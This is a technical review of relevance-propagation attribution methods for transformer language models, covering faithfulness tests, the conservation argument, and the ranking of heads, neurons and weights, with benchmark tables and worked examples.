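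Attention weights can take up even more memory. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a 4,096-token prompt produces about 537 million attention weights per layer, which occupy 1.1 GB at two bytes each, or 34 GB over 32 layers. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing them by computing attention in small tiles and recomputing the weights in the backward pass. An explicit implementation of AttnLRP needs the weights, but modified gradients work with fused kernels, because halving the gradients of the queries, keys and output has the same effect as halving inside the kernel. Finding the relevance of individual attention weights still requires a slower implementation that stores them.

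Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two to three significant digits. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a long sum can lose small relevances. LXT's tutorial therefore converts the products of activation and gradient to 32-bit numbers before summing them. Achtibat and colleagues used bfloat16 throughout and 4-bit weights for Mixtral, but left open how quantisation affects relevance.

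### Checking an implementation

The first check is that the patched model produces the same logits as the original, because freezing and halving should change only the backward pass. The second check compares the total relevance of all inputs with the logit being explained, preferably in 32-bit arithmetic.

Setting all biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest, makes this comparison simple, but it tests an altered model. Testing the original model means computing gradients for the biases in the same backward pass, multiplying each bias by its gradient, and adding the results to the input relevance. LayerNorm's offsets count as biases. In GPT-2 and BERT, the total must also include the position vectors.

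AttnLRP's total relevance will still differ from the logit because of the softmax bias, so it is easiest to test the code with frozen attention first. After switching to AttnLRP, one can compute the missing amount in each head by subtracting the relevance of its scores from the relevance of its attention weights.

If the totals disagree, taking the same sum over the residual stream at each block boundary shows where the error enters. If the total is near zero at every layer, the final normalisation is the likely cause, since all relevance passes through it. A jump at one block often means that a gate there is still doubling its relevance.

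These sums can't show that the code froze a gate where it should have used the halving rule, because both rules conserve relevance. Comparing individual relevances with those from the explicit version on a short prompt will catch that mistake.

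## Do these rules predict what happens when tokens are removed, and is conservation the reason?

A correct implementation of a relevance rule can still give high relevance to tokens that the model hardly uses. Researchers test for this by removing tokens in order of relevance and recording how the output changes.

### The token-removal test

To test a relevance ranking, researchers remove the most relevant tokens first and plot the explained logit after each step. They then start again from the full input and remove the least relevant tokens first. If the ranking is accurate, the logit falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The token-removal score is the area between the two curves, and a random ranking scores about zero.

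Suppose three words add 4, 1 and −1 to a logit of 4. Removing them in that order gives logits of 4, 0 and −1 after zero, one and two removals, for an average of 1. The reverse order gives 4, 5 and 4, for an average of 4.33. The score is the difference between the two averages, 3.33. A heatmap that ranks the second word above the first gets averages of 2 and 3.33, so its score is 1.33.

Achtibat and colleagues remove a token by setting its embedding to zero. Other researchers replace it with a placeholder or hide it from the attention heads. All three methods produce inputs unlike the text the model trained on, so part of the change in output may come from the unusual input rather than the missing token. Taking the difference between two curves helps, because a disturbance that lowers both equally cancels out. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*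 (2024) tests attributions on altered inputs that stay within the model's usual distribution.

The score also ignores the size of the relevances. Relevances of 6, 3 and 1 lead to the same removals as 100, 2 and 1. *Noiser* (2025) therefore uses a softer test, which masks random parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's relevance. However, this test removes a different amount of information for a method that spreads relevance widely than for one with a few sharp peaks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the information loss expected under each method.

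*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to conserve relevance trivially pass a check of whether relevances sum to the output. That check therefore can't replace testing what happens when tokens are removed.

### Results from 2022 and 2024

Ali and colleagues' restoring test on small classifiers favoured freezing the normalisation denominators over freezing the attention weights. They also ran a pruning test, which replaces tokens with placeholders, starting with the smallest relevance in absolute terms, and measures the squared change in the logits. Lower is better:

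| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention frozen | Denominators frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Dialogue, sentiment | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |

Freezing only the denominators beat freezing only the attention weights on all nine datasets. Freezing only the attention weights was worse than plain gradient × input on three of them. But when the denominators were frozen, freezing the attention weights as well improved the score on all nine, so the benefit of freezing one component depends on whether the others are also frozen.

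Two years later, Achtibat and colleagues tested much larger models. They removed tokens from film reviews and from 512-token Wikipedia passages given to Llama 2 7B. For Mixtral 8x7B they asked questions about a passage and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
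|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

On Llama 2, gradient × input was barely better than removing tokens in random order. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP, which freezes both attention weights and denominators, by 39% on Wikipedia and 45% on film reviews. Attention rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. The version in the table, which first weights each map by its gradient and drops negative values, beat CP-LRP on two of the three tasks.

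The Mixtral column measures plausibility, because its scoring rests on the assumption that the model relies only on the words of the answer. Achtibat and colleagues call the rise from 0.50 to 0.96 a 46% improvement, but it is a rise of 46 percentage points, so the share nearly doubled. A method can also score well on plausibility and badly on token removal. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, matched the outline of the answer better than AttnLRP on Mixtral (an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72), but its token-removal score on film reviews was −0.20, below random.

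### Where AttnLRP's gain arises

An ablation by Achtibat and colleagues starts from CP-LRP and swaps in AttnLRP's rules for one type of layer after another:

| AttnLRP rules used for | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Attention, gates and expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

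The gate rules accounted for nearly half of the gain on Wikipedia (1.44 points, against 1.64 from the attention rules) and slightly more than half on film reviews. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated MLPs, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by freezing the gate. Part of AttnLRP's lead is therefore over a gate rule that was not in the original CP-LRP.

The ablation adds the rules in only one order and has no run that combines frozen attention with halved gates. The attention rules let relevance pass through the queries and keys, but they also halve the relevance of the values compared with the residual stream, and the ablation does not separate these two effects.

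Models without gates show a much smaller gap. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP found the answer in 94% of cases and CP-LRP in 91%. The gap nearly closes on three vision transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels instead of tokens:

| Model | CP-LRP, epsilon-rule | CP-LRP, gamma-rule | AttnLRP, gamma-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
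| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

Replacing the epsilon-rule with the gamma-rule in the linear layers affected the removal-test scores far more than the choice of attention rule did. Achtibat and colleagues chose the gamma settings by running the same test, so the scores partly reflect tuning.

### Removal tests on newer language models

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* compares attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, using six datasets of questions, factual claims, reviews and tweets. It measures comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction drops when the most relevant tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how much it drops when only those tokens are kept. AttnLRP had better comprehensiveness than gradient × input in 29 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, and better sufficiency in 28, so its advantage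 over gradient × input extends beyond Llama 2. The paper lists CP-LRP as a baseline but omits it from the results table, so the results don't show whether AttnLRP's or CP-LRP's attention rule is better.

The study's own method, GIM, freezes normalisation denominators and halves the gradient through products, as AttnLRP does. It uses a softmax temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which flattens the attention weights. GIM had higher comprehensiveness than AttnLRP in 17 combinations, lower in 9 and the same in 4.

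### A test with known answers

Grammar offers a way to test heatmaps without removing anything. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 real sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The word that should matter is the verb's subject. For sentences that the model completed correctly, they explained the difference between the two logits and looked up the subject's rank in each heatmap. The scores below average 1 divided by that rank, so 1 is perfect:

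| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit, like CP-LRP, treats attention weights and denominators as constants. But it traces contributions back to the words only through the attention blocks and leaves each MLP's contribution where it arose. ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2, followed by CP-LRP, while AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. On BERT base, the size of the gradient alone scored 0.718, slightly more than AttnLRP, although it does not divide up the logit.

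The quality of the annotations can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, which is not always the subject of the verb being tested. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. Even correct labels show only which word a model should use, since it could produce the right verb form by relying on another word that is also plural.

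Similar reference labels exist in cell biology, because each cell type has established marker genes. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, applied LRP to cell-type classifiers built on transformers that take gene activity as input. Ranking genes by relevance recovered the known markers far better than ranking them by expression level. For blood cell subtypes, the relevance rankings matched the known markers more closely when the model had classified the cell correctly.

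### Removing one token at a time

You and colleagues used leave-one-out as their standard. It removes a single token, records the change in the logit, puts the token back and moves on to the next. In a purely linear model, the epsilon-rule gives exactly these values. In two BERT sentiment classifiers, the two LRP methods compared as follows:

| Ranking by | SST: correlation | SST: token-removal score | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: token-removal score |
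|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short SST sentences, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP had a slightly higher token-removal score. AttnLRP was better at finding words whose removal lowers the logit, and CP-LRP was better at finding words whose removal barely changes it. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods correlated almost equally with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP had the higher token-removal score. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on removal metrics, but their IMDB figures show the opposite.

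Ranking tokens by their true leave-one-out effects (top row of the table) gave a lower token-removal score than either LRP method, and less than half as high on IMDB. Part of the IMDB gap may arise because the removal test there deleted blocks of 16 tokens while leave-one-out deleted single tokens. On SST both deleted single tokens and leave-one-out still scored lower, so a method can agree poorly with leave-one-out and still order tokens well for cumulative removal.

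Redundant words are one reason relevance scores can differ from leave-one-out scores. Suppose two words each get half of a head's attention and both have a value of 1, while a third word gets almost no attention and has a value of 0. The head outputs 1. If one of the first two words is removed, the softmax gives its weight to the other and the output stays at 1, so leave-one-out scores both words 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. A cumulative test, which removes words one after another, would show this drop at the second removal. Frozen attention assigns 0.5 to each word's value and AttnLRP assigns 0.25, so neither would match leave-one-out. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this effect attention self-repair and found it in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset.

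### Reconciling the studies

Differences between the models explain part of the disagreement. BERT has no gated MLPs, so the gate rules that produced nearly half of AttnLRP's gain on Llama 2 can't help there. This also fits the near-ties on vision transformers and Flan-T5. But gates don't account for all of AttnLRP's advantage, because the attention rules alone improved the scores on Llama 2, and AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT in the grammar test.

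The measures also depend on different properties of the relevance scores. Correlation with leave-one-out depends on their sizes, so one or two large values can dominate it. A token-removal score depends only on their order, and the grammar test only on the position of one word. CP-LRP's better correlation on SST is therefore compatible with AttnLRP's better removal scores on Llama 2.

You et al. also bypassed the softmax in only some layers and used AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, bypassing it in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than bypassing it in every layer. Bypassing it in layers 1 to 6 raised the correlation only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers.

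The pattern was different on IMDB, where bypassing the softmax in the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. Bypassing it in the last two layers instead lowered the correlation to 0.20 but improved the token-removal score from 6.36 to 6.67. A mixture of rules tuned for one dataset and measure may therefore do worse on another dataset or measure.

For Llama-style models, AttnLRP does better on both the removal and grammar tests. For GPT-2, CP-LRP does better on the grammar test, and for BERT, which method does better depends on the measure. The leave-one-out study didn't test any gated language models, so it doesn't overturn the results on Llama 2.

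### Implementation invariance

If two networks compute the same function, an explanation should arguably be the same for both. This requirement is called implementation invariance. Leave-one-out satisfies it because it depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, but AttnLRP's half rule does not. You and colleagues demonstrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which a network can compute in two ways:

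| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule on (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule on 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Joint split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In the first row, 4 receives half of the 24, and 2 and 3 share the other half. Moving the brackets gives the larger share to 2 instead. The joint split uses the general form of the rule by Achtibat and colleagues, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance. The brackets then no longer affect the result, but only if the software treats the three factors as one product.

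The same problem arises in linear attention, a variant without a softmax, where a model can multiply either queries and keys first or keys and values first. The values receive half of the relevance in the first case, and the queries receive half in the second.

You et al. built both versions as small digit classifiers with identical weights. The two made the same predictions, but their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither heatmap agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

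Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, so regrouping them would change the function. The analyst still has to decide what counts as one operation. In the gated unit with a gate input of 2 and another branch of 3, AttnLRP treats SiLU as one operation and gives each input 2.642 of the output of 5.285. But SiLU is itself a product of its input and a sigmoid. Splitting the relevance equally among all three factors, and passing the sigmoid's third on to the gate input, would give 3.523 to the gate input and 1.762 to the other branch, which also sum to 5.285. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of an attention block as single operations, but leave developing such a rule to future work.

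### The argument from conservation

Ali and colleagues motivate their rules by conservation, and Bakish and colleagues name it as one of LRP's two key principles, alongside numerical stability. The case for it can be put in four steps:

1. An explanation should divide the output among the inputs, so the shares must sum to the output.
2. Gradient × input violates this in attention heads and normalisation layers, which gives some parts of the model too much weight and others too little.
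3. Rules that conserve relevance in every component correct these weights.
4. Correct weights produce better rankings, so conserving rules should do better when researchers remove tokens.

Step 1 is a reasonable definition of a share, but an input's share of the output can differ from the effect of removing it. Setting any factor in 2 × 3 × 4 to zero changes the output by 24, so the three effects sum to 72. For the two redundant words, the effects sum to 0, but the output is 1. A rule that conserves relevance can't reproduce the sizes of the leave-one-out effects in either case, because its scores must sum to the output.

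Step 2 is correct, as the algebra and Ali and colleagues' measurements both show.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because conservation fixes the total but not how it is divided. For example, the shares (6, 6, 12), (12, 6, 6), (8, 8, 8) and (24, 0, 0) all sum to 24. ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both decompose the logit, apart from biases, yet they scored 0.808 and 0.706 on GPT-2 small.

Step 4 has a problem because anyone can make gradient × input sum to the logit by multiplying all its scores by one number. If that number is positive, neither the ranking nor the token-removal score changes. In the earlier example, the residual stream carries 5 units of relevance, and a product inside the block doubles another 3 to 6. If the 5 belong to word A and the 6 to word B, B wrongly ranks first. Rescaling both to the correct total of 8 gives 3.64 and 4.36, so B still ranks first. Halving the relevance inside the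 block gives 5 and 3. This corrects the ranking because it changes the balance between the two routes, and the correct total follows from that change.

The benchmarks also fail to line up with conservation:

- AttnLRP lets the softmax bias absorb relevance, while CP-LRP passes everything to the values. AttnLRP still scored higher on Llama 2.
- Gradient-weighted attention rollout doesn't conserve relevance at all, but it scored 9.79 on Wikipedia. Integrated gradients conserves it up to numerical error and scored 4.05.
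- On Mixtral, gradient × input found the answer more often than CP-LRP, in 56% of cases against 50%.

These comparisons rule out conservation as a sufficient explanation for good scores. They don't prove that it is useless, because they change several things at once.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of AttnLRP can count the relevance in the softmax bias as conserved, as Achtibat and colleagues do and Arras and colleagues accept. This keeps AttnLRP consistent with LRP's accounting, but it weakens the conservation requirement. If any remainder could count as a bias, gradient × input would also conserve relevance at a normalisation layer, with nearly all of it in the bias. To exclude this, defenders must add the condition that only functions with a non-zero output when their input is zero may have a bias. That condition concerns the function being explained and doesn't follow from conservation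 alone.

They can also reply that conservation was never meant to be sufficient. Achtibat and colleagues say that a faithful decomposition must also approximate the original function as closely as possible. On this view, conservation excludes some bad rules, and other criteria are needed to choose among the rest. Conservation also gives the relevance scores a scale. A relevance of 2 can mean a quarter of a logit of 8 only if the shares sum to 8, and a ranking-based test can't measure this benefit.

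The best reply is that checking conservation finds real faults. Ali and colleagues used it to identify attention and normalisation as the components to repair, and repairing both improved scores on all nine of their datasets. The GIM ablation adds newer evidence from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Removing the halving of products lowered comprehensiveness in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Removing the frozen denominators lowered it in 22, raised it in 6 and left it unchanged in 2.

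However, the size of a conservation error doesn't predict how much harm it does. Ordinary gradients remove almost all the relevance at a normalisation layer but only double it at a product. On Qwen 2.5 3B, restoring the ordinary normalisation gradient raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, while restoring the doubling lowered it on all six. A large change in total relevance is a good reason to inspect a component, but only a test on the model can show whether a repair improves the explanation.

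## How do relevance scores rank attention heads, neurons, weights and edges?

Heatmaps over words use only the last step of the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the same pass also computes the relevance of every activation inside the model.

### Where to read each score

An MLP neuron's score is its relevance after the activation function. In a gated MLP, this is the relevance of the product of the two branches. Measuring relevance at the gate's input instead would halve the score, because the half rule assigns the other half to the second branch.

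An attention head produces a vector at each position, which its output matrix then maps to the width of the residual stream. The head's score is the dot product of this vector with its coefficients, summed over positions. The relevance of the head's attention weights also shows which positions the head used for this prediction. Computing it requires AttnLRP, since the frozen-attention rule gives the weights no relevance.

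A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features, plus an error. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and its coefficients are (1, 0.5), so its relevance is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. If the SAE writes the vector as 2.5 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (0, 1) plus an error of (0.5, 0.5), the two features receive relevance of 3.75 and 0.5, and the error receives 0.75. These shares add up to 5 only if the error is included.

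SAEs take extra training and may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

For a single weight, the score is the message that passes through it, a_i · w_ij · c_j, where a_i is the input activation and c_j is the coefficient of the output neuron. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, point out that this equals the weight times its modified gradient, so software can compute it in the same backward pass. The model uses each weight at every token position, so the score is the sum of the messages from all positions.

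An edge connects two components, such as a head and a later neuron that reads what the head wrote to the residual stream. Its score is the relevance that the later component passes back to the earlier one. Suppose the stream holds a single number and there is no normalisation. The embedding contributes 1 and a head adds 2. A ReLU neuron reads the resulting 3 and adds −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, so the logit is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

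| Edge | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Embedding to logit | 1 |
| Head to logit | 2 |
| Neuron to logit | −1.5 |
| Embedding to neuron | −0.5 |
| Head to neuron | −1 |

The scores of the three edges into the logit sum to 1.5. The scores of the two edges into the neuron sum to the neuron's score of −1.5, and the scores of the two edges out of the head sum to the head's score of 1. In a real model, an edge into a head can end at its query, key or value. Under the frozen-attention rule, only edges into the value can have a non-zero score.

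The scores of the head and the neuron shouldn't be added, because the head's score of 1 already includes the −1 that passes through the neuron. If the backward pass skips the neuron, the head's score rises to 2. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) discusses whether to skip later MLPs when ranking MLP neurons and finds that both options are biased. Leaving out later MLPs underweights neurons that act through them, while including them can credit two neurons for the same effect. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the choice matters little for the strongest neurons but a lot for a large circuit.

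### Choices that change the ranking

To rank components, researchers have to reduce many relevances, one per feature, position and prompt, to a single number. Suppose three heads have these relevances at two token positions:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Position 2 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Signed sum | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 1 | 2 | 4 |
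| Sum of positive parts | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The four methods rank the heads differently. The signed sum finds heads that raise the logit on balance, and its absolute value also finds heads that lower the logit on balance. Summing absolute values measures involvement of any kind, but it also counts noise that would otherwise cancel, and the total can only grow as the prompt gets longer.

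Rezaei Jafari and colleagues sum signed scores over a component's features. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, set negative relevances to zero before summing over a head's features and positions. This makes a head's score depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because the features of its output have no fixed meaning. Rotating the output and building the opposite rotation into the output matrix leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change the score. For example, multiplying an output of (1, 1) by coefficients of (2, −1), feature by feature, gives relevances of 2 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, the relevances are 1 and 0. The signed sum is 1 both times, but the sum of the positive parts falls from 2 to 1. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so fixes the axes.

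Researchers who average scores over prompts must also choose whether to drop the sign before or after averaging. A head with positive relevance on half the prompts and equally large negative relevance on the others has a signed average of zero. Prompts with large logits also count for more in the average, unless the researcher first divides each prompt's scores by their total.

Relevance scores also depend on the output from which propagation starts. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logits of both "is" and "are", and another adds 1 to "is" and subtracts 1 from "are". The heads score 3 and 1 if propagation starts from the logit for "is", but 0 and 2 if it starts from the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are". The difference is better for studying grammatical number, while the single logit also finds heads that make the model expect a verb, whether singular or plural. Without a stabiliser,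 signed scores for the difference equal the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other, but not once negative values are dropped.

### Attention heads in translation

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ranked the 48 encoder heads of a translation model, eight in each of six layers. They started LRP from the highest logit at each translation step and stopped at the encoder layer they were examining. They summed the relevance of each head's neurons, divided this sum by the layer's total, and averaged the result over all steps in a development set.

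In each layer, a few heads scored far higher than the rest. Most of these heads had a recognisable function. Some attended to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time, and others linked verbs to their subjects or objects. The top head in the first layer attended to rare words. On film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one. Its attention was spread out, so ranking heads by how concentrated their attention is would have missed it.

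The paper's best-known result is that removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowers BLEU (a score for overlap with reference translations) by only 0.15. Voita and colleagues found this without LRP, by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and fine-tuning the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

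The heads with recognisable functions were removed last, which indirectly supports the LRP ranking. But the remaining heads could adapt during fine-tuning, and some took over the functions of removed heads. A direct test would remove heads in order of relevance without retraining. The relevance scores also use Ding and colleagues' product rule, which splits relevance differently depending on the scale of the values. Dividing each head's score by its layer's total cancels errors that all heads in the layer share, but not errors that differ between heads. It also means that scores can't be compared across layers.

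### Heads that read the prompt and heads that recall facts

Kahardipraja and colleagues removed heads from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B without retraining the models. They used AttnLRP to separate in-context heads, which take an answer from a supplied text, from parametric heads, which recall it from training.

The method scores each head's relevance to the model's answer under two conditions. In the first, the prompt includes a text with a false answer, such as one describing Mike Tyson as a firefighter, and the model gives that false answer. In the second, the prompt contains only the question, and the model answers correctly. Subtracting a head's average score in the second condition from its average in the first gives a positive number for heads that rely on the text. Of Llama's 1,024 heads, the 100 with the highest differences count as in-context heads and the 100 with the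 lowest as parametric heads.

In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant type lowered recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer appears in the response, by 14% to 64% depending on the dataset and condition. Removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads made almost no difference. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights. The ranking also worked on a second set of questions that were not used to compute it.

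The two groups are not entirely separate, since removing in-context heads also hurt answers to questions asked without a text, probably because some of these heads process the question itself. To find the heads that do this, Kahardipraja and colleagues summed the relevance of each head's attention weights over the words of the question. They also computed a separate sum over the words of the answer in the text. Heads that scored high on the question were mostly in the middle layers, and those that scored high on the answer were in later layers.

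Two further interventions tested what these heads can do. The first copied the outputs of the question-reading heads from a prompt with a question into a biography without one. Llama then answered the missing question with a recall of 94.75%, compared with 18% for random heads. The second raised the attention of the answer-copying heads to a poem title hidden in the text, and the model copied the title with a recall of 93.45%, against 15.94%. The removal tests are better evidence than these interventions that the model needs the heads in normal use.

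One weakness of a head's difference score is that it uses only positive parts, which can't cancel across positions. A prompt with a supporting text is much longer than a bare question, so part of the score may reflect prompt length.

### Neurons in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to the neurons of Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model continues with "Arctic". Outside the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle layers, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

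Two checks suggested that this neuron is linked to cold weather. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold weather. When active, the neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector's dot product with each vocabulary entry showed that it promotes words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". Similarly, relevance for the word "sweets" after "Children love to eat sugar and" led to neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets.

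The researchers then switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron. Given "Ice bears live in the", the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". When they amplified neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responds to dryness, the model produced "desert" instead.

This shows that relevance scores can point to neurons with a clear meaning and a strong effect. It is weaker evidence that neuron 3948 was responsible for "Arctic", because the sweets neuron may have changed the output by itself. A more direct test would be to switch off only the cold neuron and compare the result with switching off other active neurons. The study also covers just a few prompts.

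### Removing weights by relevance

Hatefi and colleagues used relevance to decide which parts of a model to delete, without retraining it afterwards. To compress a model, they computed the relevance of every weight in the linear layers on 128 passages of general web text, averaged it over the passages, and set to zero the half of the weights whose average relevance was smallest in magnitude. They compared this with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input activations and needs no backward pass. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

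| Model | Unpruned | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

LRP was about as good as Wanda on perplexity, but its average accuracy on seven other tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower for all three models.

The formulas help explain why the extra backward pass improved the results so little. Wanda scores each weight using the weight and its input, and LRP also multiplies by the output neuron's coefficient c_j. But Hatefi and colleagues removed half of the weights in each row of a matrix, and all weights in a row feed the same output neuron. On a single token, these weights share the same c_j, so the two methods rank them identically.

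LRP and Wanda scores differ only over many tokens, where LRP's signed messages can cancel. If an input is 2 on two tokens and the output's coefficients are 1 and −1, the weight's LRP score is zero but its Wanda score is high. This cancellation may be why LRP needed more text. With 8,192 passages instead of 128, its perplexity on TinyLlama fell from 11.85 to 11.35, below Wanda's 11.52 with 128 passages.

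The coefficient matters more when weights from different rows and layers compete, as they did when Hatefi and colleagues looked for circuits. They tested OPT-125M, a small language model, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model reads text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". They removed the least relevant components step by step and tracked accuracy. With each method at its best setting, LRP preserved the behaviour with fewer MLP weights than Wanda or the gradient did. Circuits made of individual weights were sparser than circuits of whole neurons or heads.

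One method for removing unwanted behaviour scores each component by its average relevance on general text minus its average relevance on prompts that trigger the behaviour, then deletes the components with the lowest scores. Deleting 100 MLP neurons from OPT, about 0.3% of the MLP neurons in the layers concerned, made its responses to 93 prompts less toxic on average without raising perplexity. In a similar test with 53 prompts, deleting about 7,000 weights reduced repetitive text.

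The same prompts were used to choose the components and to measure the improvement, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would do on new toxic prompts. The score is also flawed because it can favour removing a neuron that has nothing to do with toxicity. A neuron with a relevance of −2 on general text and 0 on toxic prompts scores −2, so it would be removed before a neuron with a relevance of 1 on general text and 2 on toxic prompts, which scores −1.

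### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to score all components in one backward pass. The method, LTP, passes the predicted token's vocabulary vector backward through the model. This gives an "effective target" vector at each layer, and a component's score is the dot product of its output with that vector.

The effective target plays the same role as LRP's propagation coefficients. LTP also freezes the normalisation denominators, handles SiLU using the ratio of its output to its input, and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. At a gated product, it gives each branch a weight of 0.5. In attention, it gives 0.5 to the values and 0.25 each to the queries and keys, the same weights as applying the half rule twice. With these default weights, LTP's formulas therefore match those of AttnLRP without a stabiliser.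 LTP's main additions are the option of changing the weights and a large set of tests on components.

The tests rank heads and neurons together, set the highest-ranked ones to zero, and measure the probability of the correct token. A second run keeps only the highest-ranked ones. The score is the area under the second run's probability curve minus the area under the first's, so higher is better. AtP stands for attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. The last column shows results for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

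| Model and task | LTP | AtP | Head activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, facts | 136.45 | 120.80 | 90.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, IOI | 127.16 | 76.30 | 90.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 123.50 | 81.39 | 92.77 |
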